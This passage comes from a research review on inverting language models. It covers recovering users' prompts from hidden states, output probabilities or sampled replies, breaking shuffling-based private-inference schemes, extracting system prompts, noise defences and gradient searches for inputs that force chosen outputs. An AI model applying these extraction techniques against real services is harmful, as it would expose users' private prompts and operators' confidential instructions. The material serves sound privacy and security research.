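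The order in which SipIt tries tokens affects only its speed. It uses the gradient to adjust an embedding so that the resulting state moves closer to the observed one, then tries tokens near the adjusted embedding first. In a test on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every prompt exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the method does not depend on the text making sense. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every prompt, but took about 3,890 seconds.

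SipIt also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts on four-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, after trying about 60 and 270 tokens per position respectively. Nikolaou and colleagues present this as a test of robustness to noise, but it is one only if the observed states and the candidates' states came from different versions of the model. If the same four-bit model produced both, the rounding affected both identically.

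All these recoveries require the states at every position. For a 20-token prompt, SipIt uses 20 vectors, whereas the injectivity theorem concerns only the last. Someone who runs a model's later layers for a user would have all the states, but someone who obtains only the last one can't use SipIt, because they have nothing to check the first guess against.

### Other ways to recover a prompt from all its states

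Token-by-token matching is slightly older than SipIt. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues used it in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), ranking candidate tokens with a language model so that they tried likely continuations first. They needed about 100 trials per position on average and about two minutes for a 50-token prompt.

Thomas and colleagues accept the first candidate whose state is within a small distance of the observed one, or the closest candidate if none is. They can't look for exact matches, because the same model can give slightly different states for the same input on different runs. Graphics processors often add numbers in an unpredictable order, and the order affects the result because computers round after every addition. With three significant digits, for instance, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4)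 gives 101.

They tested this on 1,000 web texts of up to 50 tokens, using six layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. On Gemma they recovered every prompt exactly. On Llama they recovered all of them up to layer 16, 99.9 per cent at layer 21 and 99.7 per cent at layer 26. The errors mostly occurred where a text contained something unexpected, such as a stray line break or an accidentally repeated word. There, the language model ranked a wrong token too high, and the search accepted that token because its state was close enough to the correct one. Comparing every token in the vocabulary would have avoided these errors but taken longer.

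This method stops at the first acceptable match, contrary to Nikolaou and colleagues' claim that it has to score every token before choosing one. In practice, it is very similar to SipIt, whose main addition is a proof that, under the theorem's assumptions, exactly one token will match.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also work through the prompt one position at a time, but they adjust an arbitrary vector until the model turns it into nearly the observed state before testing the tokens whose embeddings are closest to that vector. On ten-token prompts to GPT-2 Small, they recovered 66.9 per cent exactly with 1,000 adjustment steps and up to 2,000 candidate tokens, and 97.5 per cent with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. Ten thousand tokens is about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so some of the improvement comes from a nearly brute-force search.

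They also ran SipIt on 100 prompts of the same kind. It recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while their two settings recovered 73 and 96 per cent at 17.8 and 30.6 seconds per token. SipIt tests an actual token after every adjustment and can stop as soon as one matches.

Most of the failures involved common words such as "the" and "of", whose embeddings are close to many others. Słowikowski and Majewski conclude that names, technical terms and numbers are easier to recover, which would be bad for privacy. This is plausible, but they count failures without dividing by how often each kind of token occurs. For example, tokens that begin with a space account for 417 of the 542 failures, but they also make up most of ordinary English text.

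An attacker can usually tell whether a recovery has worked. Słowikowski and Majewski run the recovered prompt through the model and compare its states with the observed ones. The total error stays around 10⁻¹¹ for correct recoveries, but is about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end of a recovered prompt that contains a mistake. Anyone with the weights can run this check on a guess from any method. The check works because different prompts produce measurably different states.

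In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) search for the embeddings at all positions at once. For early layers, they adjust the embeddings directly. For later layers, where the gradients can become enormous, they write each embedding as a combination of a few thousand fixed vectors and adjust the coefficients. On Llama-2-7B, they exactly recover 52.6 per cent of short prompts from layer 2, 31.7 per cent from layer 16 and 4.0 per cent from layer 32, the last layer.

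| Method | Model and layer | Prompts | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 100, of 20 tokens | 100% |
| Thomas and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 26 of 32 | 1,000, of up to 50 tokens | 99.7% |
| Słowikowski and Majewski | GPT-2 Small, last layer | 200, of 10 tokens | 97.5% |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, layer 2 of 32 | 479, of up to 63 tokens | 52.6% |
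| Dong and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, layer 32 of 32 | 479, of up to 63 tokens | 4.0% |

Dong and colleagues attribute the decline partly to later layers containing fewer features of the input text. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because Thomas and colleagues found that a similar model's states at layer 26 still identified almost every prompt. The search probably gets harder at later layers. Dong and colleagues dismiss brute force because there are too many token sequences to try, but they overlook the option of matching one position at a time.

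Their methods do cover some cases that the others don't. When the attacker can't see the weights, a separate model is trained to translate states into text, using prompts and states the attacker has collected. This model reached an F1 score of 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. The score measures how many tokens the recovered and original prompts have in common, and 100 is perfect. With access to the weights, they scored 86.9 on a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens, using the middle layer of a Llama 3 model. They call this nearly perfect, though roughly one token in eight is still wrong or missing.

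### Shuffled states

Some schemes for running a model privately on someone else's computer shuffle the model's internal states before revealing them. They may shuffle the coordinates within each state, the order of the states, or both. A state with 4,096 coordinates has more than 10¹³⁰⁰⁰ possible orderings, and the schemes' designers argued that nobody could find the original one.

Thomas and colleagues show that an attacker can recover a prompt from states with shuffled coordinates without undoing the shuffling. They sort the coordinates of the observed state and of each candidate token's state by size, then compare the sorted lists. For example, (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1) both become (1, 2, 3). If the order of the states is also shuffled, they compare each candidate with all the remaining states. Only the state from the first position depends on a single token, so they can identify it and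 continue from there. With both kinds of shuffling, they recovered between 97.6 and 99.9 per cent of prompts exactly, depending on the model and layer.

The sorted list of a state's values was enough to identify nearly every token, even though it discards which coordinate each value came from. This result is stronger evidence of separation than the absence of collisions.

*When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes a related attack on shuffled key-value caches, which store the vectors that attention needs from earlier tokens. In a test on 602 prompts, the attack recovered exactly which tokens each prompt contained, but not their order. It reads the value vectors in the first layer, which in models with rotary position embeddings depend only on the token itself, not its position. States from later layers also depend on the preceding tokens, which is why Thomas and colleagues could recover the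 order as well.

### Recovering a prompt from one final state

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) measures how much of an input a trained decoder can recover from only the last state in the last layer. Badger keeps the language model's weights fixed and trains a second model to reproduce the input from that one vector. He limits the training to about 24 hours on a modern graphics processor. The table gives the share of tokens recovered from varied web text.

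| Input length in tokens | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34.8% | 35.7% |
| 64 | 11.2% | 12.7% |
| 256 | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| 512 | 5.3% | 5.6% |

The decoder recovered almost none of the text from long inputs. Badger also trained smaller transformers himself, and at 512 tokens the decoder recovered 5.0 per cent of the input from a trained model and 4.7 per cent from one with random weights. Guessing very common tokens would probably do about as well.

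A single vector is large enough to hold that much text. Badger's small models have a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens, so 512 tokens carry at most about 6,700 bits, while a vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each holds 16,384 bits. He also trained autoencoders, models whose only task is to compress an input into one vector and reproduce it. The best one recovered 99.6 per cent of the tokens in 256-token inputs and 91.8 per cent in 512-token inputs. Language models apparently don't learn to store text in a form this easy to recover, because predicting the next token rarely requires all of the text.

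Badger concludes from a decoder's errors that language model states contain relatively little information about the input. Those errors are consistent with the injectivity theorem, under which the last state determines the whole prompt, because they give only an upper limit on how uncertain the prompt is once the state is known. A better decoder might make fewer errors, and if every state comes from exactly one prompt, a perfect decoder would make none.

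In the designs it covers, the injectivity proof applies to random weights as well as trained ones, yet the decoder recovers almost nothing from the model with random weights. The state can differ for every prompt without having any pattern that a decoder can learn in a day. Similarly, a hash of a short text can identify the text without being readable.

Badger accepts that practically every language model gives each input in a finite set a different state, so his results are best read as measurements of how much text a decoder can recover with a given amount of training. The subject matter also affects how much is recovered. Decoders working from the last state of BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, recovered 72.3 per cent of tokens from 16-token mathematical texts, compared with 40.2 per cent from general web text.

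A single state reveals much more to someone who has a short list of candidates. Suppose an attacker has the weights and knows the entire prompt except for a six-digit code. The attacker can run the model on all million possibilities and keep the one whose state matches the observed state. This requires no decoder and works for prompts of any length the model accepts. The million states only need to be far enough apart to remain distinguishable after any rounding or noise.

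Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, comes closest to directly comparing recovery from one state with recovery from all of them. He trained a decoder with 57 million parameters on 500,000 single states from GPT-2. It recovered no prompt exactly and got 7.8 per cent of the tokens right. He then adapted the design to take the states at all 32 positions of a prompt, and this version recovered 94.0 per cent of prompts exactly and 99.8 per cent of tokens. In his background section, Bell mistakenly writes that SipIt recovers a prompt from its last state alone, an error his own experiment helps to expose.

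The general meaning of a text is easier to recover from one state than its wording. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that estimates a state of 2,048 numbers from physical measurements of the device running the model. A trained network converts this state into 48 vectors, and a second model uses these to write a text with a similar meaning, which may be enough for an attacker who wants to know what someone asked about.

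### Adding noise to the states

Adding random noise to the states before storing or sending them is the obvious defence, but noise large enough to confuse an attacker also tends to ruin the model's predictions.

Random noise is less effective at preventing recovery than SipIt's guarantee suggests. The guarantee has to cover errors that point straight at a wrong candidate, and random noise rarely does. For example, if two candidates' states are 1 apart in a space with 4,096 coordinates, the guarantee covers errors up to 0.5 in length. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate has a length of about 6.4, nearly 13 times that limit. But only the part of the noise along the line between the two candidates can cause a mistake. That part also has a standard deviation of 0.1, so picking the closer candidate fails only when it exceeds 0.5, which happens about three times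 in ten million.

Bell tested 1,536 settings of Gaussian noise across five models and a range of layers. He added noise to a single state, and attackers tried to identify the right prompt from about 50,000 candidates. A setting had moderate utility if the model's most probable next token stayed the same at least half the time, and moderate privacy if the best attacker was right at most half the time. No setting achieved both, even when Bell lowered the utility requirement from one half to one fifth. At one tenth, three settings qualified, all in early layers of GPT-2 Small.

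Both thresholds are lenient. A service whose model changed its preferred next token half the time would be nearly useless, and few users would be satisfied if attackers identified their prompts half the time.

Bell first tried adding noise only in 128 directions of Mistral-7B's states, selected to hide the differences between prompts while damaging predictions as little as possible. An attacker who simply looked for the closest state succeeded 7 per cent of the time, compared with 93 to 95 per cent for other noise that did the same damage to predictions. But an attacker who knew the 128 directions could ignore them and was right every time, because the states also differed in directions without noise.

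The damage was also large, at about 7 nats (a unit for how far one set of probabilities has moved from another). This means that the noisy model typically gives the tokens the original model favours about a thousandth of their former probability.

Bell also proves a limit on noise in all directions. If we rescale the space so that every direction affects predictions equally, a budget of K nats allows a total noise variance of about 2K, so at least one of the d directions has a variance of at most 2K/d. For K = 1 and d = 4,096, the standard deviation in that direction is at most about 0.022, so two states that are 1 apart along it are at least 45 standard deviations apart. Adding directions lowers this limit, because the same total variance is spread over more of them.

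The theorem concerns the worst direction, and there may be no two real prompts whose states differ in exactly that direction. As Bell acknowledges, the theorem alone therefore doesn't explain why all 1,536 settings failed.

One kind of noise stopped every attacker in Bell's tests. It gives each coordinate a variance of σ²/F, where F measures how strongly small changes to that coordinate affect the predictions, so coordinates that affect the predictions less get more noise. Bell trained a separate decoder against each kind of noise, with access to the states at all 32 positions of GPT-2 Small's layer 6.

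| Noise | Prompts recovered exactly | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Same variance in every coordinate, σ = 5 | 22.6% | 95.3% |
| Variance scaled by sensitivity, σ = 5 | 0% | 1.1% |

The last two rows use the same σ but different amounts of noise. Bell estimates that the scaled noise worsens the model's predictions by σ²d/2 nats, which is 9,600 for σ = 5 and 768 coordinates. This estimate is accurate only for small noise and cannot be taken literally here, since even giving every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would worsen the predictions by at most about 11 nats. Still, it indicates that the noise overwhelms the state. The retrieval tests also suggest this, because the scaled noise with σ = 5 met the privacy requirement in every model and layer and so must have failed the utility requirement in all of them, even when Bell lowered that requirement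 to one fifth. The fall from 94 per cent to zero shows that enough noise can hide a prompt, but the resulting state is of little use to the model.

Other defences have similar problems. Dong and colleagues tried quantisation, randomly dropping coordinates, noise on the input embeddings, and Laplace noise, which is common in formal privacy methods. None stopped their trained decoder without badly damaging the model's output.

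Bell also changed the model itself, splitting each state into a narrow part, which alone determines the predictions, and a wide part that serves as memory. Noise can then hide much of the memory with less harm to the predictions, and this model reached the region of moderate utility and privacy that no ordinary model had. But its predictions were much worse even without noise. At about 90 million parameters, its loss was 5.80 nats per token, compared with 4.23 for an ordinary model of the same size, so on average it gave the correct next token about a fifth of the probability that the ordinary model did.

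Another option is to prevent any one party from having the states at all positions. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) proposes Cascade, a scheme that divides the token positions among several computers. The paper reports that Cascade resists both token-by-token matching and earlier attacks, and runs efficiently. The protection depends on the computers' operators not pooling their states, since anyone with all the states could again match the tokens one by one.

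## Experiments that recover a prompt from output probabilities or text

Most users of a language model see its text and sometimes its output probabilities, but never its internal states. Several groups have tried to recover prompts from these outputs. The map from prompts to next-token probabilities is almost surely injective under the assumptions covered earlier, but the map from prompts to generated text generally isn't.

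### How a trained inverter works

Most of these experiments train a second model, called an inverter, to predict the prompt from the output. The experimenter runs the target model on a large collection of prompts, saves each prompt with its output, and trains the inverter on these pairs. After training on many geography questions, for instance, the inverter may turn "Bogotá" into "What is the capital of Colombia?". The experimenter then tests it on outputs from prompts that were not in the training data.

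Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, were the first to recover prompts from a language model's probabilities. They assumed access to the full list of next-token probabilities after the prompt, which has 32,000 entries for Llama 2. They split the list into 42 pieces, converted each piece into a vector, and fed the vectors in place of words to T5, an existing text-to-text model, which they trained on about 2.3 million instructions.

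The inverter exactly recovered 26.6 per cent of held-out instructions from the base version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 23.4 per cent from the chat version. For the chat version, the vectors representing the meaning of the recovered and original prompts had an average cosine similarity of 93.6 out of a maximum of 100. An inverter trained on a single text reply instead of the probabilities recovered no prompt exactly.

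The held-out instructions came from the same collection as the training data. Exact recovery from the chat model fell on other kinds of prompt, to 8.2 per cent for requests for code and 6.6 per cent for questions from a dataset about helpful and harmless assistants.

### Why probabilities reveal more than text

Suppose a model gives these probabilities after two sums. The numbers are invented.

| Next token | After "3 − 1 =" | After "1 + 1 =" |
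|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 95% |
| 4 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 11 | 0.1% | 2% |
| All others | 2.9% | 2.5% |

Greedy decoding produces "2" both times, so nobody can tell from the answer which sum the user typed. The probabilities differ because 4 is a likely mistake for the first sum and 11 for the second. Random sampling gives more information about the prompt than greedy decoding but less than the probabilities. A hundred sampled answers would contain about three 4s after the first prompt and about two 11s after the second.

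A one-token reply from Llama 2 carries at most 15 bits, since there are 32,000 possible tokens. The next-token probabilities depend on a state of 4,096 numbers, which can hold 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Much of the information about the prompt seems to lie in the probabilities of tokens that the model would almost never produce. Morris and colleagues replaced one word near the start of a Wikipedia text with a synonym and compared the next-token probabilities. When the replaced word was far from the end of the text, the likely tokens had almost the same probabilities as before, but many of the stored digits still differed. Their inverter also performed poorly until they gave it almost all of the probabilities.

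Users can reconstruct the probabilities from some services that return only text, provided they can add a number to any token's score and get the highest-scoring token back. If the top token leads another by 3, adding 2.9 to the other changes nothing and adding 3.1 puts it first, so a binary search finds the gap. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary can take hundreds of thousands of queries for one prompt.

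### Many replies, or many steps

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, used only text, collecting 64 replies to each hidden prompt. They sampled at a temperature of 1.5, which makes the replies more varied. With only 30,000 training prompts, their inverter exactly recovered 21.1 per cent of held-out instructions from Llama 2 Chat and 41.0 per cent from the base model. The cosine similarity for Llama 2 Chat was 96.7. Increasing the number of replies to 256 barely helped. In theory, enough sampled text identifies the prompt, so the limit was probably the inverter rather than the information in the replies.

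Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the probabilities from many steps of the reply. They avoided handling 32,000 numbers per step by using the fact that the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their scores, because softmax's normalising sum cancels.

In the earlier three-token model, with a = (1, 2), b = (2, 0) and c = (0, 1), a state (x, y) gives

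log p(a) − log p(c) = x + y

log p(b) − log p(c) = 2x − y.

If an attacker measures 2 and −2, the state must be (0, 2), the one that prompt a produces. Three probabilities are enough to find a state with two coordinates, and 4,097 are normally enough for one with 4,096. In practice, Nazir and colleagues use about a hundred extra tokens, because some token vectors are nearly linearly dependent. An attacker who doesn't know the token vectors gets the state multiplied by an unknown matrix, but an inverter can also learn to recover the prompt from the result.

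This gives the final-layer state, after the last normalisation, at the end of the prompt and at each later step, but not the states at earlier prompt positions, which SipIt needs. Nazir and colleagues trained T5 on the states instead. They trained their best inverter for Llama 2 Chat on 32 steps and gave it 64 in the test.

| Method | Output used | Held-out instructions | Code requests | Assistant questions |
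|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Probabilities, 1 step | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 64 text replies | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities, 64 steps | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

The table gives the share of prompts recovered exactly from Llama 2 Chat. Nazir and colleagues do not report cosine similarity because they consider it saturated. Their token F1, which measures how much the tokens of the recovered and original prompts overlap, was 88.9 on instructions, 93.1 on code and 65.7 on assistant questions. The inverter that used probabilities trained on about 2 million prompts, compared with 30,000 for the one that used text, so differences in their results may partly reflect the amount of training data.

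None of the three inverters was trained on the set of code requests, yet the third did better on them than on familiar instructions, so unfamiliar prompts are not always harder to recover. The reason may be that replies to code requests repeat more of the request. Nazir and colleagues found that parts of a prompt often became recoverable only when the reply reached related words. In one case, the inverter recovered "afraid" after the reply mentioned "fear".

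With one step, the inverter recovered 24.3 per cent of the instructions, less than half as many as with several steps. If the first set of probabilities determines the prompt, as the injectivity result implies, the later steps add no information in principle, but they make the same information easier for T5 to use.

Results on other targets were weaker. A version trained on 16 steps and tested on 32 recovered 32.6 per cent of instructions, 21.6 per cent of code requests and 5.1 per cent of assistant questions from Llama 3 Instruct. The Llama 2 Chat inverter reached a token F1 of only 34 to 38 on system prompts without further training. An inverter trained on one model also transferred poorly to another, with a token F1 of 37.7 for instructions on Mistral 7B outputs. The text inverter, which cannot rely on quirks of one model's states, scored 61.0.

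### Recovery from a single reply

A single reply can be enough to recover some prompts. This finding came after Morris and colleagues suggested that the only foolproof protection was to return text alone and always pick the most probable token, and it makes their suggestion look too optimistic.

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, assumed access to one reply and all of the model's weights. They trained an encoder to turn the reply into vectors, from which the target model generated the prompt. Across eight collections of user prompts, this method recovered 10.4 per cent exactly from Llama 2 Chat, with a cosine similarity of 82.1. Zhang and colleagues' method recovered 4.0 per cent in the same test. Making the replies less random did not protect the prompts.

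In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) tried to recover a prompt from a single reply without access to the model's weights or probabilities, though exact recovery required its tokenizer. They had Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, generate up to 256 tokens from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, or about 38 million tokens per pass. They then reversed these texts and trained a new model on them from scratch. Predicting the next token of a reversed text means predicting the previous token of the original, so the new model can start from a reply and write backwards into the prompt.

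Suhail and colleagues then fine-tuned this inverter on 400 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and tested it on another 100. For the chat version of Qwen, they report an "exact" score of 64.77, a token F1 of 63.64 and a cosine similarity of 86.13. The "exact" score cannot be the percentage of prompts recovered in full, because each full recovery has a token F1 of 100, and the average F1 would then be at least 64.77. The score may count matching tokens instead, and it is not comparable with the exact-match rates above.

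This inverter also did worse on prompts unlike those it was trained on. When Suhail and colleagues fine-tuned it on 30,000 general instructions instead of ShareGPT prompts, its BLEU score on the ShareGPT test fell from 63 to 26. BLEU measures how many short phrases two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Results differ on whether training a model to chat makes its prompts harder to recover. Zhang and colleagues and Nazir and colleagues recovered more from base models than from chat models, and base models often repeat the prompt word for word. Suhail and colleagues recovered far more from the chat version of Qwen than from its base version. The effect may depend on how much a model's replies restate the question.

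### The original prompt and an equivalent one

Different prompts can produce the same reply, so a recovered prompt may not be the one the user typed. For example, "1 + 1 =" and "3 − 1 =" are both preimages of the answer "2". Any prompt that reproduces the replies may be enough for someone copying a commercial chatbot, but finding out what a patient told a chatbot requires the original.

A study should therefore compare the recovered prompt with the original, then run both prompts through the same model and compare the replies. Suhail and colleagues make both comparisons for their own method and two others. One is Zhang and colleagues' method, retrained for this test. The other, from Li and Klabjan's *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, uses a language model to propose and refine prompts from a few replies, without training an inverter.

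| Method | Cosine similarity of prompts | Cosine similarity of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suhail and colleagues | 86.1 | 88.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 89.4 | 86.2 |
| Li and Klabjan | 65.3 | 88.8 |

Li and Klabjan's method recovers prompts less accurately than the other methods and mostly fails to find the original prompt. But its prompts produce replies about as similar to the original replies as the other methods' prompts do, so comparing only the replies would not reveal this failure.

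Cosine similarity can also be high when a guess shares little wording with the original prompt. When Morris and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to guess prompts from a few probabilities, its guesses had a BLEU score of only 4 but a cosine similarity of 77.9. The 83 to 84 that Zhang and colleagues report on two unfamiliar datasets, where almost no recovery was exact, is therefore not very impressive. Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether the original and recovered prompts were likely to produce similar outputs. They report a success rate of over 75 per cent on new datasets, but without fine-tuning only one of the four reached that level, and the others scored between 44 and 66 per cent.

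In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) use a stricter measure of equivalence. They sample replies to the original prompt and divide each reply's probability after that prompt by its probability after the other prompt. The average logarithm of this ratio estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if both prompts give every reply the same probability.

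Their results show that a paraphrase can preserve a prompt's meaning but make the original's typical replies much less probable. For "Describe the star formation process.", GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. This means that a typical reply to the original is about 12 million times less probable after the paraphrase. A garbled string found by computer search had a divergence of 4.4, or a factor of about 80. Across 100 prompts, the best search method achieved a lower divergence than GPT-4's readable guess 92 per cent of the time. A low divergence therefore does not indicate that a recovered prompt resembles the original wording.

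A much looser standard may be enough to detect copied chatbots. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) converts each chatbot's replies into vectors, averages them, and checks whether the suspected copy's average is closer to the original's than to the average for an unrelated prompt on the same subject. This can suggest that someone copied a prompt, but it cannot recover the wording.

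Whether a recovered prompt appears equivalent to the original also depends on which questions the experimenter asks. Zhang and colleagues describe a system prompt that makes a chatbot act as a historian until the user types "CHANGE", after which it becomes a technology forecaster. Replies to ordinary questions would reveal only the historian, so a recovered prompt could match the original on all of them and still produce different replies once a user typed the keyword.

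### Why a failed inverter does not show that a prompt is safe

A successful inverter gives a lower bound on leakage. If it recovers half of the held-out prompts exactly, an attacker with the same access and similar training data could recover at least that many. Partial matches are weaker evidence, because an inverter can fill gaps with familiar phrases. Morris and colleagues' inverter reconstructed the structure of a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* but made it about *The Catcher in the Rye*. Training a second inverter on pairs with shuffled outputs could measure how much guesswork contributes.

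A low recovery rate does not set an upper bound on how many prompts can be recovered, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge. Exact recovery of code requests from Llama 2 Chat rose from 8.2 to 60.5 per cent in two years while the target model stayed the same. Recovery also depends on the amount of training data. When Ye and colleagues retrained Morris and colleagues' method on far fewer prompts, it recovered 0.05 per cent of user prompts. Changing the attack can have an even larger effect. On assistant questions, Morris and colleagues' inverter recovered 6.3 per cent from the base model, while the best of their handwritten requests to reveal the prompt recovered 64.5 per cent.

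Hu and colleagues tested prompt recovery on text that appears to contain nothing about the prompt. They told a model to love a certain animal, asked it to continue sequences of numbers, and collected 10,000 replies. Their method first fits arbitrary input vectors to these replies, then has the same model put the vectors into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the replies. The recovered prompt named the animal in 18 of 20 runs, though not in the original wording. The prompts found by seven other search methods never named it.

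The searches missed the exact wording of the original prompt, even though it fit the replies better than the recovered prompts did. The average loss on the replies was 0.410 nats per token given the original prompt, compared with 0.437 given the prompts Hu and colleagues recovered and 0.523 given an empty prompt.

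## Experiments that search for an input with a chosen output

Someone who wants a particular output from a model can use any input that produces it, not just the original prompt. Finding such an input is much easier when it can be any list of vectors than when it has to be text.

### Choosing the input vectors freely

Jiang and Haghtalab tested their surjectivity theorem on GPT-2, with arbitrary vectors as inputs and the vectors that leave the last layer as outputs. At the first position, they started with an input vector of zeros and took 200 gradient steps, which moved the model's output towards a target vector for the first token. They then fixed that input vector and did the same at each later position in turn. Outputs in GPT-2 don't depend on later inputs, so each new vector left the earlier outputs unchanged.

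The targets were 20 sentences of 7 to 37 words from 2025 New York Times articles, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training, and 25 strings of 2 to 50 random words. The search found inputs for all 45, at about 10 seconds per token. The theorem guarantees only that such inputs exist, but the experiment shows that plain gradient descent can find them in GPT-2. For some other networks, hardness proofs rule out a fast method unless P = NP.

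However, Jiang and Haghtalab chose one input vector for each output token, and GPT-2 never received its own output as input, so it did not generate these sentences from a prompt. Even in the smallest GPT-2, each vector has 768 numbers that can be adjusted to make just one token score higher than the other 50,256. The method worked equally well on random words, so its success with a news sentence is not evidence that the model had learned that sentence.

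### One vector for a whole text

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tackled a harder problem in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, which was to make a model produce a whole text from a single input vector. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the vector separately for each text. Llama-3.1-8B could produce up to 1,568 tokens of text from books, or up to 792 tokens of random words, with at least 99 per cent of the tokens correct.

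They measured this accuracy by giving the model the correct preceding text at every step. In ordinary generation, a wrong token becomes part of the input and can change everything after it, so even a few errors on this test may mean that the generated text differs greatly from the original. If there are no errors, greedy decoding reproduces the text exactly. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes exact reproduction from a single learned vector.

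Many different input vectors can produce the same text. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) notes that searches for a vector that produces a given text often end far apart when they start from different random points.

A single vector takes up one position but can hold more information than the text. In Llama-3.1-8B it can hold 65,536 bits, while 1,568 tokens from the model's vocabulary carry at most about 26,600 bits. The model therefore doesn't need to have seen the text before. Kuratov and colleagues checked this with fan fiction published after the models' release, and the limit was again 1,568 tokens. How much text fits depends on how predictable it is. The vector removed roughly the same total uncertainty from books, fan fiction and random words, but random words are harder to predict, so fewer of them fit.

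### Why a working vector may not give a working prompt

A gradient shows how to improve a vector by changing its coordinates slightly. A token can't be changed slightly, because almost all the points near its embedding don't correspond to any token. One workaround is to search over vectors and then replace each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest.

The earlier three-token model shows how a gradient search followed by rounding to the nearest token can fail even when a suitable token exists. The embeddings are a = (1, 2), b = (2, 0) and c = (0, 1), and the layer computes (x³ − x, y). The target output is b, which the prompt b produces. Suppose the search starts at (0, 0), where each token has a probability of one third. The gradient there points along (−1, −1), away from the embedding of b. A step to (−0.5, −0.5) raises the probability of b to about 65 per cent, so this vector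 produces the target. But the nearest token to it is c, and the prompt c produces a.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness* how differently a vector can function from the text nearest to it. They searched for lists of vectors that, when placed next to an input, made GPT-2 perform a classification task such as sorting news stories by topic. At the same time, they pulled the vectors towards the embeddings of an unrelated text. They tried 62 such texts on five tasks.

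The tokens nearest to the vectors had an average word overlap of about 94 per cent with the unrelated text. Accuracy on the task was within 2 per cent of that of unconstrained vectors. With one list of vectors, the model sorted news stories with 89.2 per cent accuracy, even though the nearest text was an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Vectors pulled towards a correct description of the task did no better than those pulled towards irrelevant text.

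The experiment by Khashabi and colleagues shows that the nearest text is an unreliable guide to what a vector does. Each token is the nearest one for a region of the space, and that region contains infinitely many vectors with very different effects. The experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary search would end near a misleading text, because the researchers deliberately pulled the vectors towards misleading texts.

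The alternative is to search among tokens directly, for example by changing one token at a time and keeping any change that helps. This avoids rounding, but the search can get stuck at a prompt that no single change improves, even though changing two tokens together would. A ten-token GPT-2 prompt has about 500,000 single changes and more than 100 billion double changes, so checking every pair is rarely practical.

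### How often short prompts succeed

Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make a model produce a chosen next token. They built the shortest prompts one token at a time and used gradients to choose replacement tokens in longer ones. Their success rate depended heavily on the target token.

| Target token | Models | Share reached |
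|---|---|---|
| The actual next token in the passage | Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B, Llama-7B | Over 97% |
| One of the model's 75 most probable tokens | Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B, Llama-7B | At least 85% |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking | Falcon-7B | 46% |

The first row comes from 5,000 passages and the second from 25. In the last row, a token's original rank had little effect on the prompt length needed to move it to first place. The searches did this for some of the least probable tokens with four prompt tokens or fewer.

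Bhargava and colleagues describe the other 54 per cent of tokens as "unreachable", but acknowledge that their searches give only a lower bound on what prompts can reach. Falcon's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts, and the search tried a negligible fraction of them. Asking for the token outright is also harder here than in a chat, because the model has to continue the passage that follows the prompt.

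Bhargava and colleagues left longer outputs to future work. A chosen sequence of several tokens is harder to reach because the same prompt has to produce all of them.

Cheng and colleagues measured control over a property of the text instead of its exact wording. They asked three small chat models for stories with a given formality between 0 and 1, accepted any story within 0.1 of the target, and told the model after each attempt whether its story was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the request, no model covered the full range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

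Larger models did better, but without examples, even a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. Choosing formality at random would miss by about 0.33.

Cheng and colleagues had checked beforehand that some input could produce the requested values. The failures therefore apply to a particular way of prompting, and other prompts could succeed.

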